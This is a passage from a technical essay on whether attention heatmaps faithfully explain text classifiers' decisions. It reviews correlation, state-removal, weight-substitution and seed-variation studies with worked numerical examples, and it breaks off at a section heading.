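Some algebra shows why that encoder does better. With fixed weights and no mixing, a word's attention weight is a factor in its gradient importance. Something similar holds for leave-one-out. Deleting the word at position $i$ leaves the other hidden states and their scores as they were, and softmax only rescales the remaining weights, so the logit changes by

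$$\theta \cdot z - \theta \cdot z_{-i} = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i} \left( \theta \cdot h_i - \theta \cdot z \right)$$

where $z_{-i}$ is the weighted sum without that word. A larger weight therefore means a larger effect, unless the difference in brackets offsets it. Suppose $\theta \cdot z$ is −1 and two words each have a weight of 0.2. If their values of $\theta \cdot h_i$ are −4 and −1.1, deleting the first moves the logit by 0.75 and deleting the second moves it by 0.025.

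Part of the agreement therefore comes from the design of the word-by-word classifier, but the agreement is still incomplete. At a τ of 0.65, more than one in six pairs of words are in opposite orders when ranked by weight and by effect, because words with similar weights can have very different effects. With a recurrent encoder, deleting a word can change every hidden state and every score, so the formula no longer applies.

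Training may also produce different weights in the two classifiers, so comparing the encoders doesn't completely isolate the effect of mixing information across words. The two perform about equally well in text classification, but the word-by-word models are markedly worse in question answering, so a τ of 0.84 on one of the bAbI tasks is no reason to prefer them for question answering.

### Words that hardly matter

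Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally. In the four-word review, the heatmap wrongly ranked "film" first, but τ was still 0.33. If it had ranked "awful" first and the other three words in exactly the wrong order, τ would have been 0, even though the heatmap would have correctly shown the decisive word.

The problem gets worse as texts get longer. A review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs of words. If ten words determine the classification, only 1,735 of those pairs include any of them. A heatmap that ranked those ten perfectly and the others at random would have a τ of about 0.11. A heatmap that ranked the other words correctly but put those ten at the bottom in reverse order would have a τ of about 0.78.

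Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to τ, but they give two reasons to doubt that this noise explains their results. First, gradient importance and leave-one-out generally correlate better with each other than attention does with either. Their correlation exceeds attention's correlation with leave-one-out by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI the only exception, and exceeds attention's correlation with gradients by about 0.25. Second, attention correlates better with leave-one-out in the word-by-word classifiers than in the recurrent ones, by about 0.375 on average. If irrelevant words were the only cause of the low correlations, they should have lowered these higher ones too.

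These replies show that irrelevant words do not force τ to be low, but they don't show that the heatmap misses the important words. Gradient importance and leave-one-out both measure how the same output responds to the same word, so they can agree even about the order of words with tiny effects. The word-by-word classifier has a similar advantage, because the attention weight is a factor in the effect of every word, important or not. Jain and Wallace leave open whether attention and influence agree well only on the top few words. They did not test this, because they saw no obvious way to decide how many words to count, or to correlate two lists that contain different words.

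The 20 Newsgroups result is especially hard to interpret for this reason. In a post of 115 words, ranking six decisive words perfectly and the rest at random would give a τ of about 0.10, close to the observed value, but a heatmap that missed all six could have the same score.

### Disagreement among the measures

Neither gradient importance nor leave-one-out gives a word's true influence, so a low τ could also mean that the measure is wrong. Jain and Wallace argue that poor agreement with several measures should still make people cautious about heatmaps, but they admit that nobody has an objective threshold for how high the correlation should be.

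*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with five newer measures of influence. LIME masks words at random and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the actual text. DeepLIFT compares the classifier's internal values with those for a reference input. The other two approximate Shapley values, which divide the output among the words. The study applied all five to a recurrent classifier like Jain and Wallace's and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using 500 test texts for each trained model.

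In the recurrent classifier, attention again agreed only weakly with the other measures. On IMDB, its τ with the five measures ranged from 0.20 to 0.25, whereas LIME and Integrated Gradients had a τ of 0.65 with each other, even though they work quite differently. On SST, attention's τ with the five measures ranged from 0.11 to 0.14, while the τ between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.50.

The argument that the other measures agree better with each other than with attention holds for the recurrent classifier but not for DistilBERT, a transformer. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports averages that leave out pairs of measures that share an algorithm. In the recurrent classifier, the average τ was 0.43 among the other measures and 0.18 between them and attention. In DistilBERT, the corresponding averages were 0.11 and 0.17,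 with attention computed by attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers.

They also found a sentence for which the heatmaps of all the methods looked alike, most of them highlighting the word "technically", although the average τ was 0.01. They conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation, because doing so assumes a single ideal ranking that every good method should recover. Their evidence supports this for transformers, where the established measures also have a low τ with one another. It is less convincing for recurrent classifiers of single texts, because when five measures mostly agree and attention differs from all of them, the simplest explanation is that attention ranks the words by something else.

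The 2022 paper proposes a replacement in which people check whether explanations fit human intuition. This also has a problem, because it would test whether a heatmap is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to how the classifier works.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compared raw attention weights in transformers with Shapley interaction values, which measure how much words contribute together. The correlations were weak and inconsistent. This was a preliminary analysis of selected sentences, so it indicates only that the mismatch persists when the measure allows for combinations of words.

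### Deleted words and unnatural texts

Deleting "waste" from "what a waste of time" leaves "what a of time". A classifier has probably seen few such phrases in training, so its output may change because the text is odd rather than because "waste" is missing. This makes leave-one-out a less reliable measure of a word's influence, particularly in short texts. Gradient importance avoids this problem because it requires no deletion, and Jain and Wallace found that attention weights had low correlations with both measures.

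In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) examined how much the method of removing words matters. They used seven language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters as classifiers on four English datasets. For each text, they kept the fifth of the words with the largest attention weights, averaged over all layers and heads, and either deleted the other words or replaced them with words from other texts. They checked how often this selection preserved the original prediction better than a random selection of the same size. The test ignores how words rank within the top fifth and within the rest, so it also avoids much of the trouble with τ.

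The attention-based selection won more than 60% of the comparisons under both methods in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. None of the 11 involved SST, a dataset of short film-review sentences. In 5 combinations, switching from deletion to replacement moved the result across 55%, the threshold above which Basu and Chakraborty count it as positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on an inference dataset, where the attention-based selection won 86.4% of the comparisons with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than random. On IMDB, most models did better with replacement, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review damages it badly.

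Leave-one-out deletes only one word, so it should cause much less distortion than this experiment did. Replacing words isn't neutral either, because the new words may add evidence of their own. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both methods and treating the difference between their results as uncertainty.

Their results also weaken the case for using gradients as a standard. With deletion, words selected by gradient did worse than random words in 14 of the 28 combinations, compared with 4 for words selected by attention. In one review that called a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method chose the word "a". If a heatmap for that model had highlighted the adjectives, its poor agreement with the gradients would have counted in its favour.

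Attention did less well on BERT-base. In a test of statistical significance for individual texts, words selected by attention beat random words in 33.2% of IMDB reviews, compared with 57.4% for gradients. On SST, neither method passed the test on any sentence, but the selected fifth of a short sentence is only a few words, which makes a significant result hard to get.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the title *Attention is not Explanation* suggests. In recurrent classifiers, an attention heatmap is not a reliable ranking of all the words by influence, because several quite different measures contradict that ranking. The correlation test cannot show whether the few words with the highest attention weights are also the most influential. It shows even less in transformers, because the measures of influence disagree with each other.

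### When a few words decide

Jain and Wallace found an exception in the hospital records, where they report better agreement between attention and the measures of influence when the task is to recognise discharge summaries with the diagnostic code for diabetes. They conjecture that a few words identify these patients with high precision. They also report better agreement for tweets that mention a drug's side effects.

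The average τ doesn't show this clearly. For patients with diabetes, the correlation with gradients was 0.38, about the same as on IMDB, and for the other patients it was 0.47. But if ten words in a 1,858-word summary are decisive, only about 1% of word pairs include any of them. A heatmap that ranked those ten correctly and the rest at random would have a τ of only about 0.01.

The same paper's substitution experiments provide better evidence. When the classifier had identified diabetes, shuffling the weights changed its output substantially. A heatmap is therefore more credible when the class depends on a few unmistakable words than when the evidence is spread through the text. Even then, it is more credible only for the positive class. When a classifier finds no sign of diabetes, that result may not depend on any particular word, but the heatmap will still show some words as dark.

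### One text or two

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that the negative results depend on the kind of task. In their account, when a model reads a single text, attention works as a gate, scaling each hidden state by a number computed from that state. When the model reads a pair of texts, the weights on one text also depend on the other. They conclude that the weights can explain the output for pairs but not for single texts.

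Their main evidence comes from models that give every position the same weight in both training and testing. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points from 90.7% on IMDB, but by 41.8 points from 75.7% on SNLI. They also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the judges found the words relevant in 84% of the IMDB samples and 98.5% of the bAbI samples. After the researchers shuffled the weights, the predictions were still correct in 84% of the IMDB samples but in only 24% of the bAbI samples.

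The model's design explains much of the SNLI result. Vashishth and colleagues describe an output layer that receives a weighted sum of hidden states from the first sentence only. The second sentence affects the output only through the weights, so making them equal removes its influence. Accuracy then falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three classes would achieve. In the recurrent model of Neely and colleagues, the output layer receives a weighted sum from each sentence, and equal weights reduced accuracy on SNLI only from 80.7% to 80.4%. A large drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model needs its weights to carry information, but it does not show that each weight matches the influence of a word.

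The correlations support the same conclusion. In Jain and Wallace's recurrent models, attention weights correlated with gradients at a τ of 0.36 to 0.42 on SNLI, about the same as on IMDB, and the values were lower on all the question-answering tasks. Vashishth and colleagues say that weights correlate with importance in tasks with two texts, but they measured the importance of hidden states rather than words, by removing the hidden state with the largest weight and comparing the change in output with that from removing a random one.

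Calling attention a gate also does not explain the low correlations for single texts. The description fits the word-by-word classifier equally well, yet τ for that classifier was 0.65 or more on every classification dataset. The two classifiers differ in their encoder. Vashishth and colleagues themselves exclude self-attention from the argument because each of its weights depends on two positions. Shuffling the weights in BERT did reduce accuracy substantially, even on single texts.

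## Removing the attended states from the classifier

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with the influence of words. The two can disagree even when the attention mechanism works properly, because the encoder may already have moved a word's information elsewhere. Serrano and Smith therefore use an easier test, which is whether the weights rank the hidden states, the vectors that the weights multiply, by importance to the output. If the weights fail this test, there is little reason to trust a heatmap of words. Even if they pass, trusting the heatmap still requires showing that each hidden state represents its own word.

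### How the test works

The test takes a trained classifier and changes only its attention weights:

1. Run the classifier on a text and record its output.
2. Set the weight of one hidden state, or of several, to zero.
3. Divide the remaining weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Compute the new weighted sum and run the output layer on it.
5. Record the JSD between the two outputs, and whether the top-ranked class has changed (a decision flip).

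The rescaling in step 3 keeps the weighted sum from shrinking towards zero. The output layer never receives such shrunken vectors in training, so its response to them might not be typical. In the earlier example "an awful film", the hidden states were −1.5, −1.8 and −2.1, the weights were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the probability of the positive class was 0.12. Removing the state at "film" and rescaling gives a logit of −1.70 and a probability of 0.15. Without rescaling, the logit would be −0.51 and the probability 0.38, and most of the change from 0.12 would come from the missing weight rather than the missing state.

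Removing a state can have a very different effect from removing the word at that position. If we remove the state at "awful", the probability stays at 0.12, because the other two states also contain that word's evidence. If we replace the word itself with a neutral one, all three states become zero and the probability rises to 0.5. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses a version of the decision-flip test that deletes the word from the input, because the scores are supposed to describe input words.

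Removing a state leaves the other hidden states unchanged, so the earlier formula for deleting a word from a word-by-word classifier holds for every encoder. If the weight is close to zero, removing the state changes almost nothing, whatever the state contains. If the weight is large, the effect also depends on how much the state differs from the weighted average. A small weight is therefore better evidence that a state is unimportant than a large weight is that it is important.

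### One state at a time

Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers, using six designs on each of four datasets. Three designs were hierarchical, like the network of Yang and colleagues, and three had a single attention layer over the words. In each group, one design had a recurrent encoder, one had a convolutional encoder and one had no encoder. The classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, film reviews from IMDB into ten ratings, and reviews from Amazon and Yelp into five ratings.

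The tests covered only the last attention layer. In a hierarchical classifier, that layer weights sentences, so removing a state there removes the vector of a whole sentence. The average number of sentences per text ranges from 4.3 in the Amazon dataset to 16.2 in the IMDB dataset.

For each text, they removed the state with the largest weight (the top state) and, in a separate run, another state chosen at random. Removing the top state changed the output more in the vast majority of texts, as measured by JSD. In the other texts, the two states usually had similar weights and their effects were almost equal. But even when the top state's weight was larger by 0.4, its effect was often hardly greater than the random state's. The top state's effect was clearly greater only when the difference in weight was larger still.

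Decision flips were rare. This table gives the results for the hierarchical classifiers with a recurrent encoder, as percentages of the test texts:

| Dataset | Only the top state flips the decision | Only the random state does | Each does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

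When removing only one of the two states flipped the decision, it was usually the top state, though on Amazon it was the random state in about a quarter of these cases. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the classifiers usually attend over ten sentences or fewer. The predicted class may stay the same partly because several sentences of a question about sport, for example, can each reveal its topic, so the classifier can lose any one of them.

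The random state did even worse in the classifiers that attend over words. With a recurrent encoder, at most 0.5% of texts had their decision flipped by removing the random state but not by removing the highest-weighted state. This is weak evidence that the weights measure influence, because most weights in a long text are tiny, and removing a state with a tiny weight can hardly affect the output. A more demanding test compares the highest-weighted state with the best alternative.

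### Removing states in order

Serrano and Smith next removed states one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision flipped. If a ranking puts the states that support the decision first, a few removals should be enough. Ideally, one would compare the number of removals with the size of the smallest set that flips the decision, but a text with only 20 states has more than a million possible sets. They compared four orders instead:

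- by attention weight, largest first
- by gradient, meaning the derivative of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight
- by the product of weight and gradient
- at random

With two classes, ranking by gradient amounts to ranking the states by $\theta \cdot h_i$, the logit each would produce alone, with the sign chosen so that support for the winning class comes first. The product then ranks the states by their contributions to the logit, $\alpha_i \, \theta \cdot h_i$. Consider a text with four states, where a positive logit means the positive class:

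| State | Attention weight | $\theta \cdot h_i$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The products add up to a logit of 0.45, so the classifier chooses the positive class. Removing states in order of attention weight changes the logit to 0.42, then 1.83, then −0.50, so the decision flips only after the third removal. C ranks first by both gradient and product, and removing it alone flips the decision, with a logit of −0.19.

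When states were removed in order of weight, removing B second strengthened the positive decision, because B had counted against it. Unlike an attention weight, the gradient has a sign, which gives it an advantage in a test that counts decision flips. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that under a looser definition of importance, a state could deserve a large weight for pushing towards any class. Someone looking at a heatmap usually wants to know what led to the chosen class, so the stricter definition is reasonable here.

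In the classifiers with encoders, removing states by weight often flipped the decision after fewer removals than removing them at random, but in many cases it took many more than removing them by gradient or by product. In 10 of these 16 classifiers, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the weight order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight order did.

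The correlation tests did not show whether attention and influence disagree only about items that hardly matter. For hidden states, they also disagree about items that matter more. In most of the classifiers, the states that had to be removed to flip the decision often had a total attention weight at least about 0.25 lower in gradient or product order than in weight order. A difference that large cannot come only from the order of states with tiny weights.

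The weights still contain information that the gradient lacks. In 14 of the 24 classifiers, removing the state with the highest gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing the state with the largest weight. A state may strongly support the decision but have so little weight that removing it doesn't change the decision. In all 24 classifiers, removing the state with the highest product of gradient and weight flipped more decisions than removing the top state. The product is therefore better for ranking hidden states, and it requires only one additional gradient computation.

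Many decisions flipped late, whatever the order of removal. For some classifiers and orders, at least half of the texts kept their class until all or nearly all of the states were gone. Softmax tends to produce a few large weights and many small ones, so removing states by weight takes out the large ones early and leaves many with small weights still to remove. The states that a heatmap would colour most darkly were often not enough to account for the decision. Serrano and Smith add that even the smallest flipping set would be a poor explanation if it contained hundreds of words, because nobody can consider that many at once.

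The reported fractions leave out some of the most stable decisions. When removing all but one state did not flip the decision, the study replaced the final weighted sum with a vector of zeros, and excluded the text if the class still did not change.

### What changes with the encoder

Comparing encoders is the most useful way to judge a heatmap. Among the classifiers that attend over words, those with a recurrent encoder needed the largest fraction of their attended states removed before the prediction flipped. Those with a convolutional encoder needed a far smaller fraction removed, and those with no encoder needed the smallest. Without an encoder, removing states in order of attention weight also did about as well as removing them in order of gradient, or better, although ordering them by the product of the two often did better than either.

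The tests that remove a single state show the same trend in numbers. This table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped after the removal of the state with the largest weight, or of the state with the highest product of weight and gradient:

| Dataset | Recurrent, by weight | Recurrent, by product | Convolutional, by weight | Convolutional, by product | No encoder, by weight | No encoder, by product |
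|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.3 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 6.5 | 21.2 |
| IMDB | 14.6 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 36.8 |
| Amazon | 7.9 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 35.4 | 27.3 | 39.7 |
| Yelp | 8.3 | 11.0 | 12.9 | 21.7 | 15.5 | 28.6 |

When the state is selected by the product, the percentage rises on every dataset as the encoder uses less context. When it is selected by the weight, the percentage rises on the three sets of reviews but falls on Yahoo Answers. On Amazon, the largest weight often failed to identify a state whose removal would flip the decision. With a convolutional encoder, removing a single state could flip at least 35.4% of the decisions, but removing the state with the largest weight flipped only 8.1%.

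Mixing explains the trend well. If a recurrent encoder copies the evidence from "awful" into the states of many other words, removing one state leaves the other copies in place, so the decision doesn't change until most of them are removed. The convolutional encoder can carry the evidence at most two positions in either direction, so a few removals can eliminate it. With no encoder, only the state for "awful" contains its evidence.

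The hierarchical classifiers also fit this account. Their gap between the recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller, which is expected because each state represents a sentence. A window of five sentences covers most or all of an average Amazon review, so the convolutional encoder can mix information almost as widely as the recurrent one.

Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states of ordinary LSTM classifiers point in similar directions. They kept the same type of encoder but trained it to keep its hidden states apart, then repeated the ranked removal. They report that the attention weights of these classifiers rank the hidden states more precisely.

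Two other explanations need checking. The first is that the texts contain redundant evidence. A long negative review may contain twenty complaints, and a classifier could lose half of them without changing its decision, even if its encoder mixed no information between words. Redundancy probably does increase the number of removals needed to change many decisions. But all the encoders processed the same texts, so redundancy alone cannot explain why recurrent classifiers needed more removals than the others.

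The other explanation is that in the classifiers without an encoder, the winning class is only slightly ahead of the next, so any disturbance would flip the decision sooner. Serrano and Smith noticed that removing states in random order also flipped decisions sooner in most of these classifiers, especially on Amazon. Among the classifiers that attend over words, removing one random state flipped 0.6% to 4.1% of decisions without an encoder, compared with 0.2% to 1.1% with a recurrent encoder. The classifiers without an encoder are also somewhat less accurate, which fits this explanation.

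These figures do not settle the matter, because mixing would also make random removals less harmful. If all the states contain much the same information, the classifier can lose any of them. Comparing only texts on which the classifiers were equally confident would help separate the two explanations. The late flips alone only suggest mixing, but the case is stronger when they are combined with Jain and Wallace's finding that weights correlate better with word influence when the encoder handles each word separately, since a rank correlation doesn't depend on how close a decision is to flipping.

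### Attention as a guide to informative states

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the hidden states without removing any of them. They ranked the hidden states of each test text by attention weight, grouped states of the same rank across all the texts, and estimated the mutual information between each group and the outputs.

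To make the estimate possible, they sorted the states into 50 to 200 clusters and used the cluster labels in place of the vectors. They then computed a weighted Kendall's τ between each group's mutual information and its mean attention weight. The weighting addresses a weakness of the ordinary τ by counting mistakes among the largest attention weights more than mistakes among the small ones.

They applied this to seven classification datasets, three question-answering tasks and one inference task, with three ways of computing the attention scores. Additive attention had an average τ of 0.80. "Deep" attention, which passes each hidden state through several layers to get its score, averaged 0.74. Scaled dot-product attention, which they reduced to a single linear function of the hidden state for classification, averaged 0.45. Additive attention with a bidirectional LSTM encoder had the highest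 τ of any combination, at 0.92.

This can be consistent with the removal tests, where the weights did poorly in recurrent classifiers, because a state can be informative about the output without being necessary for it. In "an awful film", each of the three hidden states predicts the negative class on its own, so removing any one of them leaves the class unchanged. Mixing can therefore produce high mutual information in a classifier whose decision flips only after many states are removed.

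The two methods also differ in scope. Pooling shows whether top-ranked states are more informative than lower-ranked ones over a whole test set, so τ can be high even when the ranking in a particular text is bad. Some of the agreement also follows from how the classifier computes its output. A state with a weight of 0.6 makes up most of the weighted sum, so the output tends to vary more with it than with a state whose weight is 0.01.

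Wen and colleagues tested whether attention learns to pick informative states or the encoder moves information to wherever the weights are large. When they froze the hidden states and retrained attention from scratch, τ stayed the same or rose by up to 0.07. When they froze the weights and trained the rest of the classifier, τ fell on every dataset, by 0.16 on IMDB, 0.71 on SST and 1.32 on 20 Newsgroups. They conclude that additive attention learns to give larger weights to more informative states, which agrees with the earlier derivative of the logit with respect to the attention scores.

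They also found that the order of the weights becomes unreliable when the weights are close together. Models with a low τ tended to have more even weights. To test this, they replaced softmax with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores, and set it to produce more uneven weights. τ then rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 model settings. Similarly, the cases where Serrano and Smith found that the top state mattered less than a random one mostly involved nearly equal weights. If two words in a heatmap have almost the same colour, the small difference between them should not count as evidence even about their hidden states.

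Wen and colleagues concede that their analysis connects the output only to the vectors that enter the attention layer, and that explaining a decision by its most significant inputs would require connecting the output to the text. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured both connections by using gradients to estimate the importance of words and of hidden states in recurrent and transformer classifiers on IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups. In every classifier, attention weights correlated notably better with the importance of hidden states than with the importance of words.

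They also measured how many words each hidden state draws on. For each state, they computed how strongly its length responds to a small change in each word's embedding. They then took the entropy of those responses, scaled so that 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence. In recurrent classifiers with ordinary softmax attention, the average was 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. An entropy of 0.71 for a 179-word IMDB review is equivalent to about 40 words sharing the influence equally, and 0.93 for a 19-word SST sentence is equivalent to about 15.

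## Substituting other weights and training rival models

Jain and Wallace also tested heatmaps by replacing the attention weights in trained classifiers with completely different ones. If a heatmap explains a decision, a very different heatmap should produce a different output. They argue that if the output stays the same, the new heatmap is as good an explanation as the original, even though it may highlight other words.

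### Shuffling the weights

The simpler of their two tests keeps the original weights but moves them to other positions:

1. Run the classifier on a text and record its weights and output.
2. Assign the same weights to the positions in a random order.
3. Compute the new weighted sum and output, leaving the hidden states as they were.
4. Record the TVD between the new output and the original one.

"Attention is not Explanation" shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and took the median change in the model's output. With a recurrent encoder, the output hardly changed for many texts that had one dominant weight. In the review containing "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006.

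That figure looks small partly because the classifier was so confident. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.016 adds about 0.48 to the logit, which would move an undecided classifier from 0.50 to 0.62. Still, the classifier usually remained almost certain that the review was negative after the weights were shuffled, which is hard to reconcile with a heatmap in which "waste" stands out.

The hospital records were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output a great deal when the classifier had identified diabetes, but much less when it had not. This fits Jain and Wallace's conjecture that a few words reveal the diagnosis.

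### Searching for the most different weights

Shuffling produces arbitrary substitutes. Jain and Wallace also searched for the weights that differ most from the original ones without changing the output:

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the original set of weights and $\tilde{\alpha}$ the substitute. The limit on the change in output, $\epsilon$, was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes add up across many possible answers. The search used gradients to find several substitutes at once, with a reward for differing from the original weights and from one another, and a heavy penalty whenever the output moved by more than $\epsilon$. The score for each text is the largest JSD between $\alpha$ and any substitute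 that stayed within the limit.

For many texts, the score was close to the maximum of 0.69, so the original and substitute weights had almost no overlap. In the review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for such substitutes to be harder to find when a single word had most of the original weight. Diabetes was again the exception, with low scores for patients whom the classifier had identified as diabetic and high scores for the others.

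The search can succeed when a recurrent encoder has spread the evidence across its hidden states. The phrase "what a waste of time" had weights of 0.08, 0.08, 0.56, 0.08 and 0.21. Suppose each state alone would give a logit of −4.2, −4.4, −4.9, −4.3 and −4.7 respectively. The weighted average is −4.72, a probability of 0.009 for the positive class. Moving all the weight to "of" gives −4.3, a probability of 0.013. The output changes by less than 0.005, while the JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.56. The JSD can be higher in a longer text, where a word might have a weight of only 0.01. Moving all the weight to that word gives a JSD of 0.67.

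Without an encoder, "of" would carry no evidence, so putting all the weight on it would bring the logit to about 0 and the probability to 0.5, far outside the limit. Jain and Wallace report that the weights do better in both tests when the encoder processes each word separately.

The limit of 0.01 also constrains the search less in some texts than in others. Substitute weights must keep an output of 0.50 between 0.49 and 0.51, but they can move an output of 0.01 anywhere from 0 to 0.02, so there is no limit on how confident they can make the classifier. The search can then succeed by shifting weight to a single hidden state that strongly supports the chosen class and had little weight before.

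### Why a substitution can be harmless

The hidden states put a ceiling on what any substitution can do. Let $R$ be the difference between the largest and the smallest value of $\theta \cdot h_i$ in a text. Then

$$|\theta \cdot \tilde{z} - \theta \cdot z| \le R \cdot \mathrm{TVD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha)$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is the weighted sum with the substitute weights, and the TVD compares the two sets of weights. The TVD is the total weight that moves from some states to others, and each unit of it changes the logit by at most $R$. In the calculation above, $R$ is 0.7 and the TVD is 0.92, so the logit could move by at most 0.65. It moved by 0.42.

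$R$ is small if the hidden states are similar, as in the three-word example. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states dissimilar, and shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions of these models more than those of their ordinary LSTMs.

Average similarity does not explain every case. Their ordinary LSTM classifier had a conicity of 0.61 on the diabetes records, not much below its 0.69 on IMDB, yet attention mattered far more when Jain and Wallace's classifier had identified diabetes. In a summary of 1,858 words, a few distinctive states would barely affect the average but could largely determine the output.

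A substitution that leaves the decision unchanged therefore shows that the decision did not depend on this particular set of weights, but the highlighted word may still have been important. The classifier may have relied heavily on "waste" and copied its evidence into the state at "was". The original heatmap would then be right about the word by luck. Anyone with access to the model can compute $\theta \cdot h_i$ at every position to find $R$, and if $R$ is tiny, shuffling the weights will provide no further information.

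### Objections to the substitution tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation results of Jain and Wallace but dispute the substitution tests. They argue that a classifier computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the encoder and the output layer, so the parts depend on one another. Replacing the weights by hand breaks that dependence, and nobody has shown that any trained model would produce the substitutes. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) similarly argues that nobody would rely on such weights as an explanation, because the model never produces them. Jain and Wallace concede that their substitutes might be unlikely under the attention mechanism.

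One can test whether a classifier's output depends on its attention weights by setting them to any values, even ones it would never compute. But this test isn't enough to show that the substituted weights are an equally good explanation, because an explanation should describe something the classifier did, and this classifier attended to "waste" and not to "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that a heatmap may be one valid explanation among several. With two classes, the output is a single number, which the model computes from 179 hidden states for an average IMDB review. Many combinations of weights will give the same number, especially when the search for substitute weights can treat each text separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that shuffling the weights did change the model's output on the CNN questions, which have many possible answers. They also found that, in the substitutes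 Jain and Wallace print for question answering, the weight had moved to another occurrence of the right word. One of these stories reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is, so either "garden" supplies the answer.

Jain and Wallace anticipated this reply. They accept that a heatmap might show sufficient but incomplete evidence, but maintain that a model with several good explanations should highlight all of them. The words in the substitute heatmap help to decide between the two positions. If a review contained both "awful" and "boring", a heatmap that showed only one would be incomplete rather than wrong. But the substitute attends to "was", which is not evidence of a bad film. This can only work if the hidden state at "was" contains evidence from other words. In that case, a heatmap drawn over words is unreliable for a different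 reason, which is that the hidden states mix information from several words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that one cannot say whether a JSD of 0.6 is remarkable without a baseline for how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. They set three requirements for weights to serve as a faithful explanation: the classifier needs them to perform well, the weights of another trained model cannot easily replace them, and they remain useful without context. They devised four tests of these requirements and ran them on two-class LSTM classifiers with additive attention.

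### Equal weights

They first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. They trained a version of each classifier with equal weights on all hidden states and compared its F1 score with the ordinary version's.

| Data | F1 with learned weights | F1 with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Hospital records, type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
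| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On AG News, learned weights improved the score by 0.004. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention cannot be an explanation where the classifier does not need it, so experiments on the two news datasets provide little evidence about attention in general. They dropped both datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

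The smaller gaps are within ordinary variation. When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained Jain and Wallace's classifiers with learned weights, the F1 scores differed from the published ones by up to about 0.02. Only the gaps for the hospital records are clearly larger than that.

When a classifier is trained with equal weights, its encoder can adapt to them. This test therefore shows that a classifier can do without attention, but one that learned its weights may still depend on them. Shuffling the learned weights tests that dependence directly, because it leaves the trained encoder unchanged. If the equal-weight classifier performs almost as well as the one with learned weights, that is a good reason to distrust a heatmap of those weights, since they add little that the encoder cannot supply. A large gap in performance is only weak evidence in the heatmap's favor, because the useful information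 in the weights may concern hidden states rather than words.

### Eight random seeds

For a baseline, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifier eight times, changing only the random seed that sets its initial parameters. They then computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between each new classifier's attention weights and the original's.

When only the random seed changed, the weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied widely on the diabetes records for patients without the diagnosis. Wiegreffe and Pinter are less impressed by the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients, because changing the seed alone could produce a large difference.

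The same result should also worry anyone who reads the heatmaps. If retraining the classifier would have highlighted different words on a doctor's display for a non-diabetic patient, the highlighting depends heavily on chance. The classifiers may have relied on different words, and each heatmap may be right about its own classifier, but even then nobody should treat the highlighted words as the medical reasons for the decision.

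Attention weights that stay stable across training runs are weaker evidence of a word's influence than they seem. Eight runs can all learn to put weight on the full stop at the end of a sentence and produce matching heatmaps, even though the full stop contributed nothing of its own.

### Rivals trained on the whole dataset

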